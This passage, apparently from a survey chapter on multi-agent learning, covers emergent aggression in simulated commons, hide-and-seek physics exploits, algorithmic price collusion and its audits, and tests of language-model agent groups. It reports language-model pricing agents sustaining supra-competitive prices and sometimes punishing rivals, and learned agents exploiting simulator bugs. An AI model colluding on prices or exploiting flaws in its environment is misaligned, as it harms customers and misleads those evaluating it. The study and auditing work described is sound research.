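Leibo and colleagues found that larger neural networks made the agents in Gathering defect more and the wolves in Wolfpack defect less, though Wolfpack also had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma in some settings. Their explanation is that a larger network makes the harder policy easier to learn. That policy is selfish in Gathering, where hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and cooperative in Wolfpack, where hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. The two games would look alike in a payoff table, which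 leaves out how hard each policy is to learn.

In both of these games, more patient agents (those with a higher discount factor) defected more. This was also unexpected, because patient agents can sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma by giving weight to future retaliation. In Gathering, the reason is probably that attacking a rival takes time now and benefits the attacker only later, when it has the apples to itself.

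### A harvested commons

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained groups of independent learners in a simulated orchard that they could destroy by picking too many apples. The chance that an apple grew back in a given step was 10% with more than four other apples nearby, 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none. An empty spot refilled after about 10 steps in a dense patch and about 100 in a sparse one, while a stripped patch stayed bare until the run ended. Agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps.

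The groups went through three phases. For about the first 900 runs, the agents moved around more or less at random and the orchard stayed healthy. Then they became good at finding apples and started to strip the orchard about halfway through each run. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random. From about run 1,500 the harvest recovered, and it eventually rose slightly above its original level.

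The agents recovered by attacking each other. When apples were scarce, they learned to use a beam to put rivals out of the game and take the apples themselves. With fewer agents picking at once, the trees had time to regrow. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, agents often stripped the orchard before the run ended. So the recovery isn't evidence that users of a commons will generally learn restraint.

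Little of this would have been visible from an agent's own score, because the agents became more skilful while their scores fell. Perolat and colleagues tracked four group measures: *efficiency* (how much the agents collected), *equality* (how evenly they shared it), *sustainability* (how late in the run they collected it, on average) and *peace* (how much of the time agents were in play). During the recovery, efficiency and sustainability rose while peace fell.

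They also drew Schelling diagrams comparing agents that used the beam with agents that didn't. Late in training, an agent always did better by using it, whatever the others did, so the predicted equilibrium was for everyone to attack. But the average return was highest when seven agents did not attack.

In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents had a beam. That agent drove the others out of a small territory and harvested there sustainably, while they depleted the rest of the map. When all the agents had beams and walls made parts of the orchard easy to defend, rewards became more unequal. On a map where one walled area was more fertile than the others, the agent that first learned to keep rivals out stayed ahead for the rest of training.

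### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a world with simulated physics. At each step, every hider earned 1 point if all the hiders were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. The hiders had the first 40% of each game to prepare. Agents could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but earned nothing for doing so.

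At first, the seekers chased the hiders. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and 10 million games later the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the map and lock them there.

Baker and colleagues expected progress to end there. But after a total of 380 million games, the seekers began moving a box next to a locked ramp, climbing the ramp onto the box, and riding the box to the shelter. They could do this because the program let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, and any box an agent held moved with it. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building their shelters.

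The designers hadn't intended box surfing, although it served the seekers' objective. It is a real finding about this program, but it doesn't predict how people would play hide-and-seek where they can't push a box while standing on it. Baker and colleagues report other exploits, including hiders that fled the play area behind boxes. To predict behaviour outside the simulation, a modeller has to watch what the agents do and check that it doesn't depend on an error in the program.

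### Unequal agents and changing rewards

Most of these experiments used identical agents and fixed rewards. Demir and colleagues trained ten agents in a similar orchard, where five earned 1.5 per apple and five earned 0.5. Agents that learned independently depleted the orchard, and the low earners fired at others more often. Demir and colleagues then tried two existing methods that adjust agents' rewards to discourage inequality. One penalised the low earners so heavily for falling behind that they stopped moving. The other led the low earners to target the high earners, since knocking them out narrowed the gap. Measuring each agent's earnings against its own range, as in the example of the prisoner with a previous conviction, removed these incentives.

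An apparent advantage can also hurt the agent that has it. In a two-player game called *Coins*, each agent earns 1 for any coin it takes but loses 2 when the other agent takes a coin of its colour. Demir and colleagues gave one agent a special ability. Whenever that agent took a coin of the other's colour, only coins of its own colour appeared for the next 25 steps. The other agent took most of those coins, so the agent with the ability ended up with less.

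An agent's reward can also depend on the rewards of some other agents. In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, Gao and Ventresca (2026) gave agents a bonus based on the rewards of certain neighbours in a network. The choice of neighbours affected how aggressive agents were in an orchard and how much they cleaned a shared river.

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves best responses unchanged, but it can change what learning agents do. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, tested methods in which agents pay each other to cooperate. One uses tokens of a fixed size, which must be worth at least

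$$\max\left(P - S,\ \tfrac{1}{3}(T - R)\right).$$

In a prisoner's dilemma with $R = -1$, $P = -2$, $T = 0$ and $S = -3$, a token worth 1 is just enough. If all payoffs were ten times larger, the token would have to be worth 10. When rewards changed during training, cooperation under this method fell sharply in almost every test. A method that based payments on the differences between agents' rewards mostly kept cooperation going, but it relies on agents reporting their rewards truthfully.

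Other recent work aims to get agents to cooperate when each learns only from its own rewards. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026), an agent predicts how the other agent will respond to each action and uses its own reward estimates to guess how good the result would be for the other. It normally gives weight to the other's interests, but defects for a while if the other's actions leave it worse off than expected. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners reached a welfare of 2 per round. When one of them played against this agent, welfare rose to 5.99 out of a possible 6.

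The agent's threat to defect was less useful in a small river-cleaning game. Welfare was 14 with two ordinary learners, 16 when an ordinary learner played with the agent that sometimes defected, and 18 when it played with a version that always cooperated. These are averages of five runs, which varied a good deal. The method also requires observing the other agent's actions, and Morri and colleagues have tested it only with two players.

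### Telling a finding from an artefact

A simulation can show that an outcome is possible in a particular world, with a particular learning method and parameters, and how the outcome changes when the modeller alters one of them. It can't show how often the outcome would occur among people or firms, who can do things the agents can't. Perolat and colleagues point out, for instance, that their agents could not bargain or appeal to local officials. An outcome may also be possible even if it hasn't appeared in the simulation, since box surfing took hundreds of millions of games to appear. A result may depend on accidents of training, which several checks can help to detect.

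*Modellers should repeat the training with different random seeds.* The seed determines the agents' initial networks and their random choices. If an outcome occurs in one training run out of five, there is about a 50% chance that it won't appear in any of three runs, but only about a 1% chance that it won't appear in any of 20. Baker and colleagues used three seeds for their main result, Morri and colleagues five and Altmann and colleagues 20. Modellers should also plot each run separately, because if agents cooperate in some runs and not in others, the average may not resemble any of the runs.

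*Pair agents from separate runs.* Agents that trained together may have settled on habits that work only with each other. To test for this, researchers use *cross-play*. *ConventionPlay* (2026) describes the results as a matrix,

$$X_{ij} = J(\pi_i, \pi_j),$$

where $J$ is the joint return when policy $i$ plays with policy $j$. If each policy comes from a different run, the diagonal holds the scores of agents playing with partners from their own run, and the other entries hold the cross-play scores.

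*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers. They score only if they pull the same lever, and the score is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine, so agents from separate runs rarely match. Separately trained agents could all find the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out. The paper's method, *other-play*, gets them to do so by training each agent with a partner for whom the interchangeable levers are shuffled.

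In more complex games, cross-play can reverse the ranking of training methods. The table gives scores from the cooking game Overcooked V2, reported in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), and from three-player Hanabi, a card game, reported in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021).

| Game and training method | Partners from the same run | Partners from separate runs |
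|---|---|---|
| Overcooked V2, first kitchen: ordinary joint training | 172 | 36 |
| Overcooked V2, second kitchen: ordinary joint training | 194 | −30 |
| Overcooked V2, second kitchen: programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 | 231 | 218 |
| Hanabi: other-play | 23.98 | 17.36 |
| Hanabi: off-belief learning | 20.52 | 20.41 |

For the third row, Chirra and colleagues asked a language model to write a program that would cooperate well with unfamiliar partners, but the model could test drafts only with partners from its own run. Most of the programs kept most of their score with new partners, though the score of those written by Claude Opus 5 fell from 209 to 120 in the second kitchen. Agents can also pass the test if they share a starting point. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents from five separate runs did about as well with each other as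 with partners from their own run. All had started from a policy that imitated human drivers, and training discouraged them from straying far from it.

An outcome that disappears in cross-play may still be a good prediction for copies of one product that trained together, but it is a poor prediction for products from different companies. The same problem arises in simulations of pricing software. Agents that score well in cross-play can still fail with other partners, because all the runs used the same method.

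Trained policies form an equilibrium only if no agent could gain by changing only its own policy. In small games, the modeller can calculate the largest possible gain exactly. In large games, the modeller usually trains a new policy for one agent while holding the others' policies fixed. If the new policy earns more than the old one, the original policies were not in equilibrium. Failing to find an improvement doesn't prove that they were, because a better learner might still find one.

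Morri and colleagues' always-cooperating agents fail this test. Two of them playing the prisoner's dilemma together earned 3 each per round, but an ordinary learner trained against one of them earned 3.7, while the cooperating agent earned 0.7.

*Varying scarcity and discounting.* An orchard may collapse because the agents' interests conflict, or because they give too little weight to the future. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of an immediate one, but at $\gamma = 0.9$ only about 0.003%. An agent with the lower $\gamma$ would have little incentive to let a sparse patch regrow, even if it owned the whole orchard.

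Training one agent alone helps to separate these explanations. When Perolat and colleagues did this with the same kind of learner, it harvested sustainably, which suggests that the collapse in groups came from the agents' interaction. They had to use a smaller map for this test because one agent couldn't have depleted the large one.

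## A case worked through: pricing algorithms

Researchers have studied how sellers' programs settle on high prices between them, from a small model to real petrol stations. Pricing programs are already common. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 algorithms helped set the prices of about a third of the top 1,600 products on Amazon.

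### Two shops and fifteen prices

Much of the research builds on a 2020 paper by the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello. In their model, two shops sell similar products, and in every round both set a price without seeing the other's. If A charges $p_A$ and B charges $p_B$, A sells

$$q_A = \frac{e^{(a-p_A)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_A)/\mu} + e^{(a-p_B)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

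and makes a profit of $(p_A - c)\,q_A$. Each unit costs $c = 1$, and both products have a quality of $a = 2$. The number $\mu = 0.25$ measures how different the products seem to customers, who switch shops more readily when it is small. Customers can also buy nothing, which has an appeal of $a_0 = 0$.

A's profit is highest when $p_A = c + \mu/(1 - q_A)$. Both shops meet this condition at a price of about 1.473, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single round. Somebody who owned both shops would charge about 1.925. If these were the only two prices, the shops would be in a prisoner's dilemma:

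| | B charges 1.925 | B charges 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges 1.925** | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.12, 0.37 |
| **A charges 1.473** | 0.37, 0.12 | 0.22, 0.22 |

With other prices available, a shop's best reply to a rival charging 1.925 is to charge about 1.66, which earns it 0.41. Suppose the rival answers by charging the Nash price for one round before returning to 1.925. With a discount factor of 0.95, the shop that undercut gets $0.41 + 0.95 \times 0.22 \approx 0.62$ over the two rounds, compared with 0.66 if it had kept charging 1.925. So even a brief punishment could sustain the monopoly price, which is one of the many outcomes the folk theorem allows.

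Calvano and his co-authors gave each shop a Q-learning program that chooses from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Unlike the drivers on Braess's network, each program remembers both prices from the previous round. There are 225 such pairs of prices, so a program has to learn $225 \times 15 = 3{,}375$ estimates. It experiments at random a great deal at first, and then less and less. An index places the average price $\bar p$ that the programs end up charging between the two benchmarks:

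$$\text{index} = \frac{\bar p - 1.473}{1.925 - 1.473}.$$

It is 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price.

The programs settled on prices well above the Nash price. To find out what kept prices there, the economists forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The rival cut its price in response, and then both prices returned to their earlier level. The economists concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting. That conclusion is largely why the paper drew attention from competition authorities, since sellers that keep prices high through retaliation look like a cartel, even if nobody agreed to anything.

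### An audit of the punishment

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same duopoly, stopped their learning and tested them. The average index was 0.67, which corresponds to a price of about 1.78. They also reproduced the original result when they forced one program to undercut the other. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and in 1,006 pairs both programs went back to what they had been doing before. The undercut earned an extra 0.035 in its own round on average and lost 0.208 afterwards. It was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

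The results of their other tests are harder to square with punishment:

- *A forced price rise.* When the researchers made one program raise its price to the monopoly level, which benefits its rival, the rival still reacted by cutting its price in 960 pairs, to about 1.51 on average.
- *New partners.* When they paired programs from separate training runs, as in cross-play, the index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. It fell just as far when both programs came from pairs that had settled on the same price.
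- *An opponent that really punishes.* They wrote a program that charges a high price until somebody undercuts it and the Nash price forever after. Of the 2,048 trained programs, 77% undercut it within four rounds and so lost the high price for good.
- *The best possible deviation.* Once a partner's policy is frozen, the most that a program could earn against it is an ordinary calculation. Let $s$ be the last pair of prices and $\sigma(s)$ the partner's next price. Then

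$$V(s) = \max_p\left[\pi(p, \sigma(s)) + 0.95\,V(p, \sigma(s))\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the profit from one round and $V$ the value of all rounds from $s$ onwards. The best plan earned 17.5% more than the trained program did, on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already playing a best response.

A program forced to undercut for one round goes straight back to its old policy, so the undercut can lose money even when a longer plan would make money. The best plan accounts for the partner's reaction in every later round and may keep deviating. Calvano and his co-authors reported that about half of their pairs were in equilibrium, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read that procedure as considering single price changes from the usual path, so the two sets of figures can both be right.

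The four tests aren't equally informative, because a real punishment scheme could react to price rises too. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) describes a Q-learning program from another pricing game, where the monopoly price is 4. The program charges 4 if both sellers charged 4 or both charged 1 in the last round, and 1 otherwise. It would punish a rival for charging 5 just as it would for charging 3. Two copies also return to 4 from any starting point. Even so, the threat works, because no rival can gain by deviating from 4.

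By the same reasoning, it isn't decisive that 89% of the audited pairs had only one pattern of prices to return to, wherever they started. The new-partner test shows that the programs' behaviour didn't carry over to new partners, but a threat could still have worked on the original one. The profitable deviations are the best evidence against the punishment account, because a threat does little to deter a rival that earns more by ignoring it.

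Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that prices stay high because the programs stop experimenting before they find profitable deviations. If so, giving the programs more prices to explore in the same training time should weaken coordination. The index did fall, from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200.

Their main runs used a fixed training length, whereas Calvano and his co-authors trained each pair until its behaviour had been stable for a long time. In five pairs trained in the original way, the best deviation still gained 10.4%. The audit covers only programs that store their estimates in a table, in one market. Whatever the reason for the high prices, customers still pay about 1.78 instead of 1.47.

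### Other ways to reach high prices

Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza described how correlated mistakes can produce cooperation without memory, and therefore without threats. Suppose two Q-learners play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If both have been defecting for a while, each one's estimate for defecting falls towards 1. If both also have a somewhat higher estimate for cooperating, left over from earlier rounds, they will switch to cooperation at about the same time and get 3, which raises their estimates for cooperating further. Their estimates are wrong in the same way at the same time because both learn from the same joint actions.

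If this is the cause, prices should fall when programs also learn what the prices they didn't charge would have earned. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found this with programs that give no weight to future rounds. An experiment by Eschenbaum and colleagues, reported by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, also fits an explanation without punishment. Programs that observed only their own last price kept prices high even with new partners, though they couldn't respond directly to a rival's price.

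*Demand models that leave out the rival.* Many firms use something simpler than Q-learning. They fit a demand curve to their own past prices and sales, and charge whatever price the curve implies is best. Suppose A's true sales are

$$q_A = k - b\,p_A + g\,p_B,$$

but its program fits a line in $p_A$ alone. If B's price has tended to rise by $\rho$ whenever A's rose by 1, the fitted line has a slope of $-(b - g\rho)$ instead of $-b$. A loses fewer customers by raising its price when B raises its price too, and the program concludes that customers don't care much about price.

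With no costs, the program's best price is the one at which sales equal the price times the steepness of the fitted line. If both shops charge the same price $p$ and stay there, then $k - (b-g)p = (b - g\rho)p$, which gives

$$p = \frac{k}{2b - g - g\rho}.$$

With $k = 2.5$, $b = 1$ and $g = 0.4$, the price is 1.56, the Nash price, when the shops' past prices are unrelated ($\rho = 0$). It rises to 1.79 when $\rho = 0.5$ and to 2.08, the monopoly price, when $\rho = 1$.

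So the outcome depends on whether the sellers' prices move together, and two papers from 2026 disagree about how often they will. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies sellers who first test random prices independently and then rely on their fitted curves. If they all start too low, they all raise their prices in later rounds, and that shared movement creates the correlation. If every seller's test prices average $s$ and vary very little, long-run prices reach the monopoly level when $s$ is below the Nash price or above the monopoly price, and stay at $s$ when it is in between.

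Baek and colleagues prove that two sellers end up charging more than the Nash price for at least a quarter of all possible pairs of average test prices. They find the same tendency in simulations based on the Greater Boston rental market, with different kinds of flats and a finite number of rounds.

In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) let sellers keep adding random variation to their prices. If this experimentation continues at full strength, the independent variation outweighs the correlation and prices converge to the Nash level. If it fades too quickly, prices can settle at almost any level, depending on chance. Wu and Zeevi also let sellers choose whether to include rivals' prices in their demand models. Those who did always earned more than those who didn't, so in equilibrium every seller includes them and prices are competitive.

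The two results are compatible because sellers stop experimenting in one and continue in the other. To know which applies, an analyst has to find out how long firms keep testing prices and whether they know enough about their rivals to build the better model. A firm that can't observe its rivals' prices doesn't have the choice that Wu and Zeevi give it.

*A commitment without a threat.* In the duopoly of Calvano and his co-authors, suppose A commits to a price of 1.60 and never changes it. B's best reply is about 1.53. A then earns 0.24 and B earns 0.28, both more than the 0.22 each would earn at the Nash price. A isn't playing a best response, but it doesn't threaten B either. Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and colleagues generalised this kind of situation in 2024. As Baek and colleagues summarise it, one seller commits to a learning algorithm whose regret vanishes, which is a basic test of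 good learning, and prices still end up above the competitive level if the other seller more or less optimises against it.

Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, point out that most simulations give both pricing programs the same learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor. In a pricing game with seven prices, they let each of two designers choose from 1,000 combinations of these settings, and simulated all one million pairs. The designers' choices had a single equilibrium, in which prices were noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. The designers would have had to choose their settings jointly to get very high prices.

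This resembles the earlier result for drivers on Braess's network, where the benefits disappeared once designers tuned each driver separately. Designers who pick settings together to raise prices also intend the result. The simulations count profits earned while the programs are still learning, so experimenting lowers the total. Programs that train offline before they reach the market, as those of Calvano and his co-authors did, can experiment without losing profits. Sellers who all buy their programs from the same supplier may also end up with matching settings without planning it.

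Several of these mechanisms can operate in one market. For each one, the table lists evidence that would favour it and a change that should lower prices if it is the main cause.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Change that should lower prices |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Sellers answer a price cut with a larger cut than a best response would be, and no deviation pays | Stop programs from reacting to rivals' past prices |
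| Correlated mistakes | Prices are high even if programs remember nothing | Update the estimates for prices that the program didn't charge |
| Rival left out of the demand model | Sellers' prices move together, and their models understate how sensitive customers are | Keep testing prices independently, or add rivals' prices to the model |
| Commitment | One seller could earn more this round by changing its price, but never does | Have that seller optimise each round too |

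### Sellers built on language models

In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put language models in a market much like this duopoly. The models received instructions in plain language and wrote notes and plans for themselves between rounds. They kept prices above the competitive level. The researchers inferred that the models were punishing price cuts from how each model's prices followed its rival's past prices, and from what the models wrote about price wars.

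In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) argue that neither kind of evidence is enough. A seller that only maximises its current profit still lowers its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit that a rival cuts, and a model's written reasoning may not be what determines its prices. Tran and Yu copy a running market, force one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compare the rival's next price in the two versions. Both versions use the same random numbers, so any difference between the two prices normally comes from the cut.

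| Seller | Price index | Reply to each unit of a rival's cut |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning program | 0.73 | 1.30 |
| GPT-5.2, with the instructions of Fish and her co-authors | 1.23 | 1.01 |
| gpt-oss-20b, with the same instructions | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against copies of itself | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that copies its last price | 1.17 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that undercuts | 1.16 | 1.00 |

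Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, learned to keep its price high when it trained against a rival that copied its last price, because undercutting wasn't profitable. But it never learned to retaliate, so a rival could undercut it without being punished. When it trained against a rival that undercut, it learned to match the cuts. Two copies of the first version earn almost the same profits as two copies of the second, and the difference in how they defend their prices shows only when one seller is forced to cut its price. Even the second version's defence was weak, since only four of nine training runs produced sellers that punished effectively, and a rival could still gain from cuts of up to 5%.

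Of nine pricing agents built on models that followed instructions without further training, only one punished its rival. Others charged high prices for reasons that had little to do with competition. An equilibrium shouldn't depend on the currency, so multiplying all prices and costs by ten should leave the index unchanged. But Qwen3-8B's index fell from 1.86 to 0.98, which suggests that the model was reacting to the size of the numbers in its instructions. GPT-5.2's figures are averages over eight sessions, only two of which looked like a cartel. OpenAI has since released more capable models.

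Tran and Yu conclude that Q-learning programs do punish in this game, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found no effective deterrent. Both audits find that the rival reacts to a one-round price cut and that the cut is unprofitable. They disagree about whether a threat should count if it fails to deter a cleverer deviation. The one-round test may be enough to predict what an unsophisticated competitor would face, but the full calculation is the relevant one for predicting whether high prices would survive a competitor that studies the program and optimises against it.

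### Petrol stations in Germany

Simulations can't establish whether any of this happens in real markets, and Bichler and colleagues found little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. The best-known field study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), covers petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017 and the law requires stations to publish their prices.

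No public record lists which stations bought the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how stations set prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), an article for competition lawyers by two of the researchers, explains the method. The team measured how often each station changed its prices and how quickly it responded to competitors, the price of crude oil and the local weather. If at least two of these four measures shifted sharply within four weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the shifts came in the summer of 2017.

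Stations that adopt may differ from those that don't, for instance in expecting demand to grow. To account for this, the team predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, assuming that headquarters often helps with the cost. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%. There was no such rise at stations without a local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none did. The 28% figure that Bichler and colleagues repeat for markets with two stations comes from an earlier version of the study.

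The software is unlikely to have simply predicted demand better, since that would have helped isolated stations too, and they showed no effect. Competition must have weakened in some way. After all the stations in a market had adopted the software, each became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to respond to a price rise. Clark and Ershov compare this to punishment or price matching.

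We can't tell from the data which mechanism was responsible. The researchers studying the stations couldn't freeze the pricing programs and force one to deviate, as was done with the Q-learning programs. They also didn't know which software each station used. If neighbouring stations bought software from the same supplier, their prices might have risen because the supplier used their combined data, even if no program had learned to retaliate.

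### When people decide whether to delegate

Simulations usually assume that every seller uses a program, but Normann and colleagues let people choose whether to use one. Their 300 participants played in pairs as sellers of identical products and set whole-number prices from 0 to 5. Customers bought from the cheaper seller and paid up to 4. Each participant played five repeated games, and each game had a 95% chance of continuing after every round. The program charged 4 and punished any departure from that price by charging 1.

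A third of the participants set prices themselves throughout. Another third could hand over all their pricing to the program at the start of each game. The rest could ask it for recommendations and overrule them. All participants practised against the program first, and those who could use it saw how much it had earned in an earlier experiment.

In the first game, average prices were 0.64 higher with full delegation than without a program. But by the fifth game, people without a program had learned to cooperate and reached an average price of 3.12, which was 0.40 higher than with full delegation and 0.90 higher than with recommendations.

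When both sellers delegated, they always charged the monopoly price. But after the first game, both sellers delegated in only about a quarter of the pairs in the full-delegation group. In about half, a person faced a program, and prices were lower even though the person could have kept charging 4. People who received recommendations tended to follow the advice to cut prices after a deviation, but often didn't follow the advice to raise them again. A model that assumed both sellers delegate would have predicted the correct price for the pairs that did, but got the direction of the overall effect wrong.

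The experiment is consistent with the German data, where margins also rose only when all the stations in a small market had adopted algorithmic pricing. Firms may be quicker than laboratory participants to delegate all their pricing decisions, and slower to overrule a program that sets thousands of prices a day.

### Tests and remedies

Regulators could test sellers' programs without knowing how they work. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, sets out such a test. It counts a seller as competitive if its swap regret vanishes, which means that it couldn't have earned more by consistently replacing one of its prices with another. Each seller can meet this standard whatever its rivals do, and a regulator can check it from market data alone. To pass sellers whose regret is at most $r$ and fail those above $2r$, with a chance of error of at most $\delta$, the number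 of rounds the regulator needs is at most proportional to

$$\left(\frac{k\,p_{\max}}{m\,r}\right)^2 \log\frac{k}{\delta},$$

where $k$ is the number of possible prices, $p_{\max}$ the highest of them and $m$ the lowest probability with which the seller tries any price. Halving either $r$ or $m$ quadruples the data required.

An advantage of this test is that its result doesn't depend on why prices are high. If both shops in the duopoly always charge 1.925, both fail because each could have earned 0.07 more per round by charging 1.66, whether they were punishing each other or had merely stopped experimenting. The test's weakness is that it depends on the seller's costs, which a regulator may not know. Hartline proposes assuming whichever cost makes the seller's regret smallest. But charging 1.925 is a best response for a shop with a unit cost of 1.53 instead of 1, so a shop that hardly ever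 changes its price could pass unless the regulator can rule out such a high cost.

Other remedies assume that punishment is the problem. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, change what the programs learn from. They reduce a program's reward by

$$\lambda \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_p \left|P(p \mid \text{rival deviated}) - P(p \mid \text{rival cooperated})\right|,$$

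where $P$ is the probability that the program charges $p$ and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. A program that ignores its rival's last move pays nothing. They also nudge the programs towards the competitive equilibrium. Collusion between Q-learners fell substantially in two kinds of market. They prove that a strong enough penalty removes every outcome that depends on a threat of punishment, but they take it as an assumption that such threats are what keeps learned prices high.

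The penalty could also discourage ordinary competition, since a seller that maximises its current profit also lowers its price when a rival does. Some legal scholars would go further and ban any algorithm that uses rivals' past prices, according to Carissimo and colleagues. In the models of Baek and colleagues and of Wu and Zeevi, a ban could backfire because it would make sellers leave rivals out of their demand models, and this omission allows prices to drift upwards.

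If high prices depend on two programs having trained together, regulators could try to separate them, perhaps by making firms retrain. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's new-partner test suggests that prices would fall at once. But Calvano and his co-authors found that when programs with new partners kept learning, they partly recovered their high profits after tens of thousands more rounds. Regulators would then have to repeat the remedy, and its effect would last longer if firms changed their prices less often.

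*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that language-model agents should be certified before they make market decisions. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) tests regulatory schemes on simulated sellers, including one based on an economic model of cartels that face antitrust enforcement. Tran and Yu's results suggest that a certifier should force deviations and vary the currency, since neither a seller's prices nor its written reasoning reliably shows whether it punishes deviations.

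### What the law covers

Competition law deals most easily with people who agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement. British authorities found such a cartel among poster sellers on Amazon, who used simple algorithms to coordinate their prices.

Cases about shared data are less straightforward. RealPage supplies software that landlords use to set rents. Plaintiffs brought more than 20 lawsuits against it in 2022 and 2023, claiming that the software let landlords coordinate on higher rents, and the US Department of Justice sued in August 2024. A similar private lawsuit from January 2023 concerns hotels in Las Vegas. Clark and Ershov compare the claims to "hub-and-spoke" collusion, in which competitors coordinate through a common supplier instead of talking to each other. Plaintiffs in such a case don't need to show that any program learned to collude, because they can point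 to the supplier and the information that passed through it.

Programs that learn separately leave no such evidence. Hartline notes that the law still focuses on explicit agreements, so sellers who arrive at the same prices without one are generally acting legally. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the federal government, suggested in 2018 that the law might have to change if evidence of harm accumulated. One option it raised was to make firms accused of anti-competitive behaviour prove that their algorithms hadn't contributed to it. Another was to review software suppliers' liability.

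## Testing groups of language-model agents

Companies mostly test a language model's behaviour one copy at a time. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, names only two exceptions in the documents that companies publish with new models: some basic tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and a simulated business contest called Vending Bench Arena. An experimenter can test whether a model behaves as well in a group as it does alone by giving it the same task in both settings and comparing the results.

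Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a test in which four copies of a model choose between two options, such as two investments, and can talk before voting. The facts they all know favour the worse option, but some copies also know facts that the others don't, and all the facts together favour the better one. A single copy given all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of four chose correctly in about 85% of cases with Claude Mythos 5, but in only 17% to 36% with the other models, below the 50% expected by chance.

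When agents share a resource, the experimenter has to compute what a good result would be. It helps to compute both the best result a planner could achieve by controlling every agent and the result self-interested agents would settle on. When the group depletes the resource, these benchmarks help explain why. If the planner would have depleted it too, the group hasn't failed. If only the planner would have preserved it, self-interest is enough to explain the loss. If self-interested agents would also have preserved it, the group did worse than self-interest alone would explain.

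### An energy reserve that runs dry

In 2024 Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published GovSim, a simulation in which groups of language-model agents share a renewable resource. Most groups failed to preserve it. Other researchers have since repeated the test in other languages and added ways for agents to punish each other. A collapsed resource doesn't by itself show why the group failed to preserve it.

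*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) computes both benchmarks for four households that share an energy reserve. Each household needs 10 kWh at night and has 7.25 kWh left over from the day, so together they need 11 kWh a night from the reserve. A reserve that holds $S$ regains $rS(1 - S/K)$ each day, where $K = 60$ is its capacity. It regrows fastest when half full, gaining $rK/4$ a day. The researchers varied only $r$, which changed this maximum from 13.75 kWh a day, more than the 11 kWh the households need, to 9.17 kWh, which is less.

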